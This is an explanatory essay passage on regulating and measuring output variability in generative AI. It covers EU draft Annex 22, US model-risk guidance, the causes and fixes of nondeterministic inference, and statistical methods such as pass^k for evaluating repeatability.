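The second rule is easy to misread because the draft contrasts "deterministic" models with models that have a "probabilistic output". A classifier that reports a 97% probability of a crack sounds probabilistic, but it satisfies the rule if it reports 97% every time it receives the same photograph. The inspectors clearly meant to include such classifiers, since another clause requires manufacturers to record the model's confidence score for each prediction.

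The third rule begins "Following the above", which presents the exclusion of generative AI as a consequence of the other two and leaves unclear whether a generative model that had been made deterministic would qualify. Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who leads the drafting, gave different reasons in a talk in December 2025. According to McGhee's (2026) summary in *Innovation and Regulation*, which no regulator has vetted, he was concerned that language models confidently give incorrect information and that their training leads them to answer when they should admit uncertainty. A model could do both identically on every run, so if these are the main concerns, a rule about identical outputs addresses them only indirectly.

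### The evidence a manufacturer would need

A model that passes the scope rules must also meet acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If human inspectors find 95% of cracked vials, the model must find at least 95%. The draft requires "adequate statistical confidence" but does not specify whether the estimate or the lower end of the confidence interval has to reach the target. In the IDx-DR trial, the estimated sensitivity reached the published target but the lower end did not. Drapeau reports that most manufacturers have never measured the error rate of their human processes, so many would struggle to state the target.

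The test data must be independent of the training data. A manufacturer can collect them after training or set them aside before it. If it sets them aside, the developers must never have had access to them, the system must log every access, and no copies may exist elsewhere. The manufacturer must also record how many times it has used the data, since reuse can lead to the model being tuned to the test. An employee who may have seen the test data can help to train the model only if this is unavoidable, and then only alongside a colleague who has not seen them.

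During testing, the system must record which features of the input contributed to each decision, and somebody must review these features before approving the results. This review could reveal a classifier that rejects vials because of a smudge on the camera lens. The manufacturer should also consider an "undecided" outcome when the model's confidence is very low. For example, vials with a crack probability between 40% and 60% could go to a human inspector. This is sensible, but the draft sets no limit on how many vials may be left undecided, so a manufacturer could make a poor model look accurate by leaving all the difficult ones undecided.

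After approval, the model, the surrounding system and the whole process come under change control. A new type of glass would count as a change because it alters the objects the model receives as input. The manufacturer would have to justify not repeating the test. It must also have a way to detect unauthorised changes, and must monitor the model's performance and any drift in its inputs.

Drapeau argues that a manufacturer could not meet several of these requirements with a supplier's language model.

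| Requirement | Difficulty with a supplier's language model | Would identical outputs solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test data | The manufacturer cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot show that the test documents were not among them | No |
| Feature review | The model's explanation of an answer is more generated text and may not match how it computed the answer | Only in part: experiments on the input become easier |
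| "Undecided" outcome | A high token probability does not mean that a statement is true | No |
| Change control | The supplier may change the model or its instructions without the manufacturer's knowledge | Only in part: some changes become easier to detect |

The table supports the inspectors' decision to exclude today's hosted language models, but mostly for reasons other than variation. A manufacturer could solve the first and last problems by training a small generative model on its own documents, but the ban would still apply.

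### What human reviewers would have to do

Manufacturers may use generative AI for non-critical work, such as drafting training material, but qualified and trained staff must be responsible for making sure that the outputs suit their purpose. The annex's other principles "may be considered where applicable", so a manufacturer would not have to set an acceptance criterion, build a test set or measure how often its reviewers miss an error.

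The draft is stricter about human review of the models it covers. If a classifier only advises a human operator, the manufacturer may test it less but must then define the operator's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency, and keep records. For the most critical processes, this may mean checking every output.

Reviewers who check outputs one at a time can miss a pattern of errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, Sachin Bhandari, who advises companies on compliance, describes an AI tool that classified the risk of deviations, or departures from the approved process. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it looked for words such as "sterile", did not find them, and rated every deviation as medium or low risk, although some were high. The quality team approved each rating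 because it looked reasonable. Bhandari and the client found the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site.

Reviewers also become less vigilant over time, especially if the model is usually right, as Alstrup acknowledged in the talk. This is a serious weakness because a human reviewer is the only safeguard the draft requires for generative AI in non-critical work.

### The revision

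The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes from a February meeting between regulators and industry (EMA, 2026). In one of the main objections, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the inspectors to set expectations for models whose outputs vary and models that learn continuously, instead of excluding them. It also criticised the division of all uses into critical and non-critical, because risk comes in degrees and the draft never explains what makes an impact "direct".

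Alstrup described three options in December: keep the ban, allow language models in critical uses under human oversight, or allow them with technical safeguards (guardrails). By May 2026 the discussion had moved towards the second and third. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' group, said in Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters had to decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models and focus instead on a model's impact on patients and products and on ways to reduce the risk.

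EMA then held a workshop, with an open session on 30 June and a closed meeting of the drafting group on 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions to experts, which included what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, how guardrails could stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. The invited experts included academics and other regulators, but EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker from an industry association for each of the six topics. The drafters therefore heard the case for relaxing the ban mainly from associations whose members would benefit, though this does not make the case wrong.

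EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report. In February it had hoped to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027. That date fits EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), which schedules the inspectors to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the annex was still a draft on 4 November, so its drafters may yet soften the proposed ban.

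### Two rules that do not require identical outputs

US bank regulators have also left generative AI out of their guidance on models, but for another reason. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance from 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), covers statistical models and non-generative AI. It recommends that banks have independent experts challenge a model, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor it in use.

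A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions as well as answering questions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators do not mention variation, and they do not treat determinism as a reason to include a system, since the guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. Generative AI could therefore come within scope once the technology and the methods for testing it are changing less quickly, even if its outputs still vary. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces that the regulators will issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future".

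The EU's AI Act shows that a binding rule can require consistency without requiring identical outputs. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. This consistency applies to the level of performance, so a model that is 95% accurate every month could comply even if some of its individual answers differ from run to run. A deterministic classifier could violate Article 15 if its accuracy falls to 80% when the applicants change. A weakness of this approach is that the article sets no number for "appropriate", so somebody still has to decide what level is good enough and how to measure it.

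### Does exclusion leave real use without criteria?

Critics of excluding generative AI argue that people will use it anyway, and that a rule that leaves it out gives them no standard to meet. Drapeau describes a case that offers some evidence for the first claim. In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had put AI-generated specifications and production records into use without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA could act without AI-specific criteria because existing rules already made the quality unit responsible for approving such documents. However, those rules don't limit how often the model that produces the documents may be wrong.

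The objection applies more strongly to SR 26-2 than to Annex 22. The bank guidance neither forbids generative AI nor describes how to test it, and tells banks to rely on their own risk management. It is also non-binding, even for the models it covers. Annex 22 is clear that manufacturers should not use generative AI for critical uses.

The draft's problem is the boundary between critical and non-critical uses. Suppose a language model finds and summarises past deviations for an employee investigating a contaminated batch. Because the employee makes the decision, the manufacturer may call the use non-critical. But if the summary leaves out the one earlier case that explains the contamination, the employee may reach the wrong conclusion, and patients may receive a harmful product. The "non-critical" label exempts the manufacturer from nearly all of the draft's requirements for evidence. The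 more ambiguous the term "direct impact" is, the more uses manufacturers will label non-critical.

Supporters of the ban can reply that criteria are only useful if somebody knows what evidence would be sufficient, and EMA was still asking experts about this in June 2026. If it published weak criteria now, manufacturers could treat meeting them as proof of safety, and withdrawing permission from working factories would be harder than granting it later. This is a good reason to keep generative AI out of the most critical decisions for now, but a much weaker reason to require so little just below that line, where the same models are already allowed. Requirements that increase with the possible harm, as ISPE proposes, would close much of this gap, and the inspectors could adopt them while keeping a ban for the decisions where an undetected error would be most dangerous.

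## The view that generative models can be made repeatable

If language models are kept away from critical decisions because their outputs vary, one response is to remove the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that differences between outputs at temperature zero are an engineering fault, and that people tolerate them only because language models seem random anyway. The company found the cause and removed it, but this made its server much slower. By November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues had reduced the extra delay to between 4% and 17%, as they report in *Detent*.

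### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so identical scores produce identical text. But the scores can differ slightly from run to run because of the way computers add.

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 64-bit format keeps about 16 digits. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ exactly would take 22 digits, so the computer drops the 0.1, and the result depends on the order of the operations:

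$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Language models usually run in a much coarser format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 and then adds 0.0027, the result rounds back to 1 each time.

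Rounding makes results differ between runs only because the order of the additions can change. Thinking Machines Lab points out that, when a language model generates text, this order doesn't depend on which of the graphics processor's (GPU's) simultaneous calculations finish first, although that is a popular explanation. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same answer each time.

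The order of addition depends on server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, which grows and shrinks with traffic, and the software divides the work among the GPU's cores in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that requires adding four numbers. If the request is alone, two cores share the work and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four requests, each core handles whole requests and computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. The batch size therefore affects the rounding, even though the other users' text never enters the calculation.

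Usually one token is so far ahead that a tiny change makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can reverse their order. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the text after it can differ too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and again on a busy server. The two outputs for each request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

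### One thousand answers to the same question

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. The other differences came later.

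The company then replaced some of the model's kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. The new kernels are batch-invariant, which means they add up the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. Only three operations needed new kernels, because only these add up long lists of numbers.

| Operation | Purpose | Change |
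|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Rescales the numbers for each token | One core does the whole sum for a token, even if other cores are idle |
| Matrix multiplication | Applies the model's weights | The work is divided in the same way for every batch size |
| Attention | Draws on earlier tokens | The earlier tokens are split into pieces of fixed size |

For attention, a standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when it needs four cores, and into a different number of pieces when the load changes. The new kernel always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The server also has to store new tokens alongside the earlier ones before it computes attention, so that the boundaries between pieces don't depend on how much of the text it has already processed.

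The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard software took.

A thousand runs of one prompt can't prove that the method always works, but later tests support the result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests that ran each of several prompts 50 times in batches of varying size and content. Standard serving produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt. The deterministic mode of SGLang, an open-source serving program, produced only one output for each prompt.

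### Which tokens are vulnerable

In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured the probabilities that models assign to tokens. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, 50 times per configuration, and varied the other questions in the batch. They compared tokens only up to the point where any of the runs diverged, so each comparison was between tokens that followed the same text.

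Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The scores themselves varied by similar amounts throughout, so the difference comes from the softmax formula. With only two possible tokens, the probability of the first is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}.$$

If the gap between the scores grows by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, but one of 99% only rises to 99.1%.

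The variation was similar across models, processors and model sizes. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in repeatability mainly because some have more near-ties or write longer answers. The effect of length fits the earlier finding by Atil and colleagues that longer outputs vary more. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers could use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how prone a model is to this variation. This would take much less computation than repeating every test, but it is still only a proposal.

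### More precise arithmetic

Another remedy is to leave the order of additions alone and make the rounding errors smaller. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 500 mathematics problems at temperature zero. They used 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. The text differed between set-ups for more than 90% of the problems in BF16, but for only 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format.

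FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged.

This approach makes differences rarer but doesn't rule them out, so it can't satisfy a rule that requires identical outputs. However, it also reduces differences between types of GPU, which batch-invariant kernels don't address.

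Changing the number format a model runs in can change the text it produces. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs, but outputs differed between the two formats on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and test. For 19% of a set of maths problems, one small model's final answer was right in one format and wrong in the other. A company could therefore have a repeatable system whose outputs an auditor running the same model in a different format can't reproduce.

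### Seeds, greedy choice and identical computation

Suppliers and engineers use "deterministic" for at least three different measures.

| Measure | What it fixes | What can still change the text | Does it guarantee the same text on other hardware or software versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random seed | The random numbers used to draw tokens | Rounding that shifts the probabilities | No |
| Always taking the likeliest token | The rule for choosing a token | Rounding that reverses a near-tie | No |
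| Bitwise-identical computation | Every score, down to the last bit | Random draws, unless the seed is fixed or the temperature is zero | Usually not |

A fixed seed alone isn't enough to make output repeatable, because the same random number can select different tokens if their probabilities differ slightly between runs. Suppose the seeded number is 0.6650 and the software picks "normal" whenever the number is below that word's probability. If the probability is 0.6652 in one run and 0.6648 in the next, the software picks "normal" in the first run and another word in the second.

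If the model's scores are bitwise identical from run to run, a fixed seed makes sampling repeatable even at a high temperature. SGLang's method, described by LMSYS, uses the seed to compute a noise value $g_i$ for each token, adds it to the token's score divided by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total, $z_i/T + g_i$. When the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing from the softmax probabilities, but the same input and seed always give the same token. Developers can therefore have varied answers to different requests and still reproduce each one.

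Each guarantee of identical computation applies only to a particular set-up. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical text regardless of which other requests the server is handling, but not after a change of hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs sharing the model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a 2026 conference paper, solves part of this problem with kernels that produce the same bits however many GPUs share the model.

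### Support and costs in 2026

The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, both have a deterministic mode. According to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's mode was still in beta in late November 2026, though its developers had tested it on dozens of models. In 2025 LMSYS recommended SGLang's mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, but SGLang's documentation from May 2026 also lists production as a use.

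| Source | What they measured | Result, compared with standard serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | First batch-invariant kernels, after improvement | 62% more time |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | SGLang's deterministic mode | Up to 56% less text per second |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | Batch-invariant kernels | Up to 74% less text per second |
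| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times the delay per token |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Their own system, Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the delay per token |

The built-in modes did not necessarily get worse over the year. The later studies used larger models on several GPUs, and Xin and colleagues recorded their highest figures on overloaded servers, where the queue of requests kept growing.

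Newer systems reduce the slowdown in different ways. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recompute a few dozen tokens at a time in batches of a fixed size, and discard everything after the first mismatch. Only requests that need identical outputs go through this check. In SGLang's deterministic mode, by contrast, one such request among 11 more than halved the speed of the whole batch. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately and then pad every batch to the same size with dummy requests.

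Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises when the software chooses between kernels according to the batch. Detent fixes the few values this choice depends on, after 10 to 20 minutes of tuning for the expected traffic.

They also measured the effect of load by giving Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load. With standard SGLang, the text changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33, although accuracy stayed at about 94%. With Detent, the text was identical at the two heavier loads but could differ at the lightest, for which the researchers had tuned the system differently. A company that retunes such a system should therefore treat the retuning as a change to the product, even though the model is the same.

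Much of this work serves model training rather than assurance. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another adjusts its weights, and small numerical differences between the two programs can ruin the training. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 with standard software but reached 0.84 when both programs computed identically. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep making identical computation more efficient.

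Hosted services offer much less. OpenAI's documentation page *Advanced usage* says that a seed gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Each response carries a fingerprint that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says that this configuration may change a few times a year and that there is a small chance outputs will differ even when the fingerprint matches. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, however, says that some variation is "not uncommon" under the same conditions.

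Even these controls are disappearing. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the company's newer interface has no seed setting and that the older one marks it as deprecated. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to models, Claude Sonnet 5 is another model without a working temperature setting.

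### Would a repeatable language model satisfy Annex 22?

A medicine manufacturer could download an open-weight language model, freeze it and run it on its own server with batch-invariant kernels at temperature zero. The model would no longer learn and would give identical outputs for identical inputs, so it would meet the first two scope rules for critical uses in the EU's draft Annex 22. But the third rule excludes generative AI and large language models by name.

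On one reading, the third rule only spells out what follows from the other two, as its opening words suggest. The inspectors would then have excluded language models because they assumed that their outputs always vary. That assumption is false for this manufacturer's model, so the reason for the exclusion doesn't apply and the model should qualify.

On the other reading, the exclusion does not depend on whether a model's outputs vary. It makes no exception for language models whose outputs are repeatable, and the inspectors could have stopped after the second rule if variation had been their only concern. The lead drafter's worry about confident errors also supports this reading, since that worry applies to repeatable models too.

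An inspector would probably follow the second reading, because the text names the technology, so a manufacturer that relied on the first would take a large risk. The first reading is still a useful criticism of the draft. If the inspectors object to variation, the second rule already deals with it, and the third bans some models unnecessarily. If they object to confident errors, a requirement to measure those errors would be more direct.

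The rule on identical outputs also needs a clearer definition of "input". As Thinking Machines Lab notes, an ordinary server is deterministic if all users' requests count as its input. A manufacturer could use this to argue that a shared server complies, although nobody could recreate the same traffic to check. A classifier that processes photographs in batches of varying size can also produce slightly different scores, so a vial very close to the threshold could pass in one batch and fail in another. The risk is much smaller than with a language model, because a classifier makes one decision per photograph rather than one per token, but strictly speaking it would still break the rule. The inspectors could clarify the rule by requiring that an output depend only on the request, the model version and a recorded list of settings.

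### Practical objections

The most obvious objection is that making a model repeatable slows it down. Even a 10% loss of speed would matter for a public chatbot with millions of users, but a factory that summarises a few hundred reports a month would hardly be affected if each took twice as long. The factory could even avoid special kernels by processing one request at a time on a fixed set-up, since the batch size would then never change. It would also have to stop the server from reusing stored results from earlier prompts because, according to Xin and colleagues, this can also change the order of additions.

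A more serious problem is that most companies rent their models. A customer can't install kernels on a supplier's servers or stop the supplier from changing them, and none of the settings described above guarantees identical text. Customers can run open-weight models themselves, but not models whose owners keep the weights private. Alternatively, suppliers could sell access to a frozen, batch-invariant version at a higher price. The technology for this exists, and an auditor with the same set-up could rerun a request and check the supplier's output bit by bit.

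Hardware also wears out. If a manufacturer replaces its GPUs after five years, it may no longer be able to reproduce an output from the year before. It could keep one old server for investigations and treat the new hardware as a change that requires comparing its outputs with the old ones. This is inconvenient, but factories already have to manage changes to other validated equipment.

Repeatability is hardest for systems that use outside information. If a model searches the web before it answers, the pages it finds may have changed since the last run. Even a bitwise-deterministic model will then give a different answer, because its input is different. The developer can record every page and tool response and replay them to the model later, which lets investigators reproduce an incident exactly. However, a test with recorded pages only shows how the system responds to those pages, and new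 ones will appear after approval.

Identical computation removes the variation caused by random sampling and rounding, but a user who rephrases a question may still get a different answer, and a repeatable answer may be wrong. Exact repeats may be common enough for a guarantee of identical outputs to matter in a factory where software fills in the same form each time, but hardly anyone in an open conversation sends exactly the same input twice.

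## The view that varying outputs should be measured over many runs

A company that rents a language model usually cannot make its outputs repeatable, but it can run the model many times and count how often the result is acceptable. Supporters of this approach treat variation as a property to measure and report, as a laboratory does when it weighs a sample several times and gives the mean and the spread. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) treats each output as one draw from a probability distribution, so a tester needs many draws to learn about the distribution. The maker of iPredict-DR did something similar when it tested repeat photographs.

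The difficult part is knowing how far to trust the resulting average, because repeating questions and adding questions reduce different errors.

### Two sources of error in an average

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 questions. The model answers 100 of them correctly every time, and it answers each of the other 100 correctly 60% of the time. Its true average is 80%, but the tester sees only which answers were right.

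The measured score can miss the true average because the tester happened to pick easy or hard questions, or because the model was lucky or unlucky on the questions it received. If the model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, the result of one run has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and the average of $K$ independent runs has a variance of $p(1-p)/K$. Let $W$, the within-question variance, be the average of $p(1-p)$ over all the questions the tester could have picked. Let $B$, the between-question variance, be the variance of $p$ from question to question. By the law of total variance, the $K$-run average on a randomly chosen question has a variance of $B + W/K$. Averaging over $N$ independently chosen questions divides this by $N$:

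$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{B}{N} + \frac{W}{NK}$$

In the example, every $p$ is 0.2 above or below the average, so $B = 0.04$. $W$ is the average of 0 (for the questions the model always gets right) and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, which is 0.12. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is $\sqrt{0.16/200}$, or 2.8 percentage points, with one run per question and $\sqrt{0.052/200}$, or 1.6 points, with ten. Further runs reduce only the part of the variance that contains $W$, so the standard error cannot fall below $\sqrt{0.04/200}$, or 1.4 points, unless the tester adds questions.

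| Runs per question | Standard error for new questions | Standard error for these 200 questions | Result of mistaking runs for new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 2.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The last column shows the result of treating 200 questions with ten runs each as 2,000 separate questions, which is the same mistake as counting repeated runs of IDx-DR as new patients. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the full formula in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* and simulate the mistake with 20 tasks run 20 times each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, and the mistaken one was 2.5.

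The formula assumes that the tester chose the questions independently and at random. If the 200 questions covered only 20 documents, with ten questions on each, the true error would probably be larger, because a model that misreads a document may get all ten wrong. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that extra runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

One run per question, like one run per patient in a medical trial, gives a valid standard error for new questions but cannot separate $B$ from $W$. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, $B/(B+W)$ in this notation. It is 1 for a model whose result on each question never changes and 0 for one with the same chance of success on every question. In the example it is 0.25. On two agent benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES, stability varied considerably with task difficulty and model ability.

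### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

The middle columns of the table correspond to a distinction that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the questions that could have been in it. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure if the test contains the whole job, for example if an assistant only fills in the same 200 forms. Most buyers care about generalized accuracy, because their users will ask new questions.

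Either kind can be estimated by averaging the scores on each question, but the error bars differ. For benchmark accuracy, only the within-question variance matters. For generalized accuracy, the tester has to include the between-question variance too, or can fit a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly, $a_j$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ is the question's difficulty. The statistician assumes that the difficulties come from a bell curve and uses the answers of all the models to estimate its width. Averaging a model's predicted success over the whole curve, and not just over the questions in the test, gives its generalized accuracy.

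NIST tried these methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. Its summary of the work, *New Report*, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, so a clear difference between two models on the benchmark could become unclear on the wider population of questions. The mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. NIST also found that the intervals for benchmark accuracy are too wide when evaluators use a common shortcut, which is to divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. In the worked example with ten runs, this shortcut would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 0.8.

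The split between $B$ and $W$ also differed between tasks with the same average score. The models scored about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. On "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, their results varied between questions but were fairly consistent on each one. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, their results varied less between questions and more between runs. More runs would therefore improve the estimate for "Formal Fallacies" more than the estimate for "Penguins in a Table".

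The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, as NIST acknowledges. One is that the difficulty of the questions follows a bell curve. The worked example would violate this assumption, because the model being tested always answers half the questions correctly. Those questions would need an infinitely low difficulty, which a bell curve does not allow. A tester with enough questions and runs may prefer the wider interval, which does not depend on how difficulty is distributed.

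NIST has also drafted guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, describes the guidance as voluntary and says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. Princeton scholars made a similar point in their response, *NIST benchmark reliability*. They said that their results from over 500 benchmark runs of 14 models agreed with field reports of agents doing worse in real use than on benchmarks.

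### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures describe what happens when a model attempts the same question $k$ times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For a question with success probability $p$ and independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

The tester computes these for each question and then averages over the questions. In the worked example, the model succeeds on all eight attempts for every question in the reliable half and for 1.7% ($0.6^8$) of the others, so its pass^8 is about 51%. A model with an 80% chance of success on every question has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is only 17% ($0.8^8$). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k is never below the average success rate raised to the power $k$, so 17% is the lowest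 pass^8 possible with an average of 80%. Pass@8 is above 99.9% for both models.

Pass^k describes repeated attempts at one task. If eight customers each ask a different, randomly chosen question, the chance that all eight get correct answers is 17% with either model. The difference between 51% and 17% matters to a company that sends the same kinds of request every day and wants to know how many of those kinds the model handles reliably.

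Pass@k became popular in tests of code generation, where a programmer can run several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. An agent talked to a simulated customer, changed records through software tools and had to follow the company's rules. The test then compared the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail tasks was below 25%.

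Models have improved, but the gap remains. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Average success | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 runs | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
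| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 89.3% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Astra succeeded every time on more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on nearly all the tasks. Kimi-K3 would be better if attempts were cheap and successful ones could be reliably identified, and Astra would be better if the agent had only one chance.

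When an agent fails a business task, it may already have done something that trying again would not undo, such as refunding the wrong order. Of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, 81% ended normally after the agent had used a tool that changes records.

The middle results column is a plain count of tasks, and most of its figures are lower than those Li and colleagues publish. They raise each task's observed success rate to the power 20, which gives 17.6% for Kimi-K3. They chose this method because it still separates weak models that never get 20 successes on a task, but they acknowledge that it is biased. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs adds 0.36 to their total, although one run failed. An unbiased estimate from $c$ successes in $K$ runs is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{K}{k}$, the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes.

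Some of the variation also came from outside the models. The simulated customer's wording changed from run to run, and technical errors counted as failures. The results therefore reflect both repeatability and robustness, which is closer to real use but makes it harder to tell whether the model caused a particular failure.

### How much agent scores change between runs

Agents work in many steps, so a small early difference can change every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It tested three models with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) at two temperatures. Ten runs of each of the twelve combinations produced 60,000 attempts.

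The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The gap between extremes exaggerates the usual variation, and the standard deviations were only 0.7 to 1.8 points. But a developer who ran an old and a new version once each could easily see a two-point difference due to chance.

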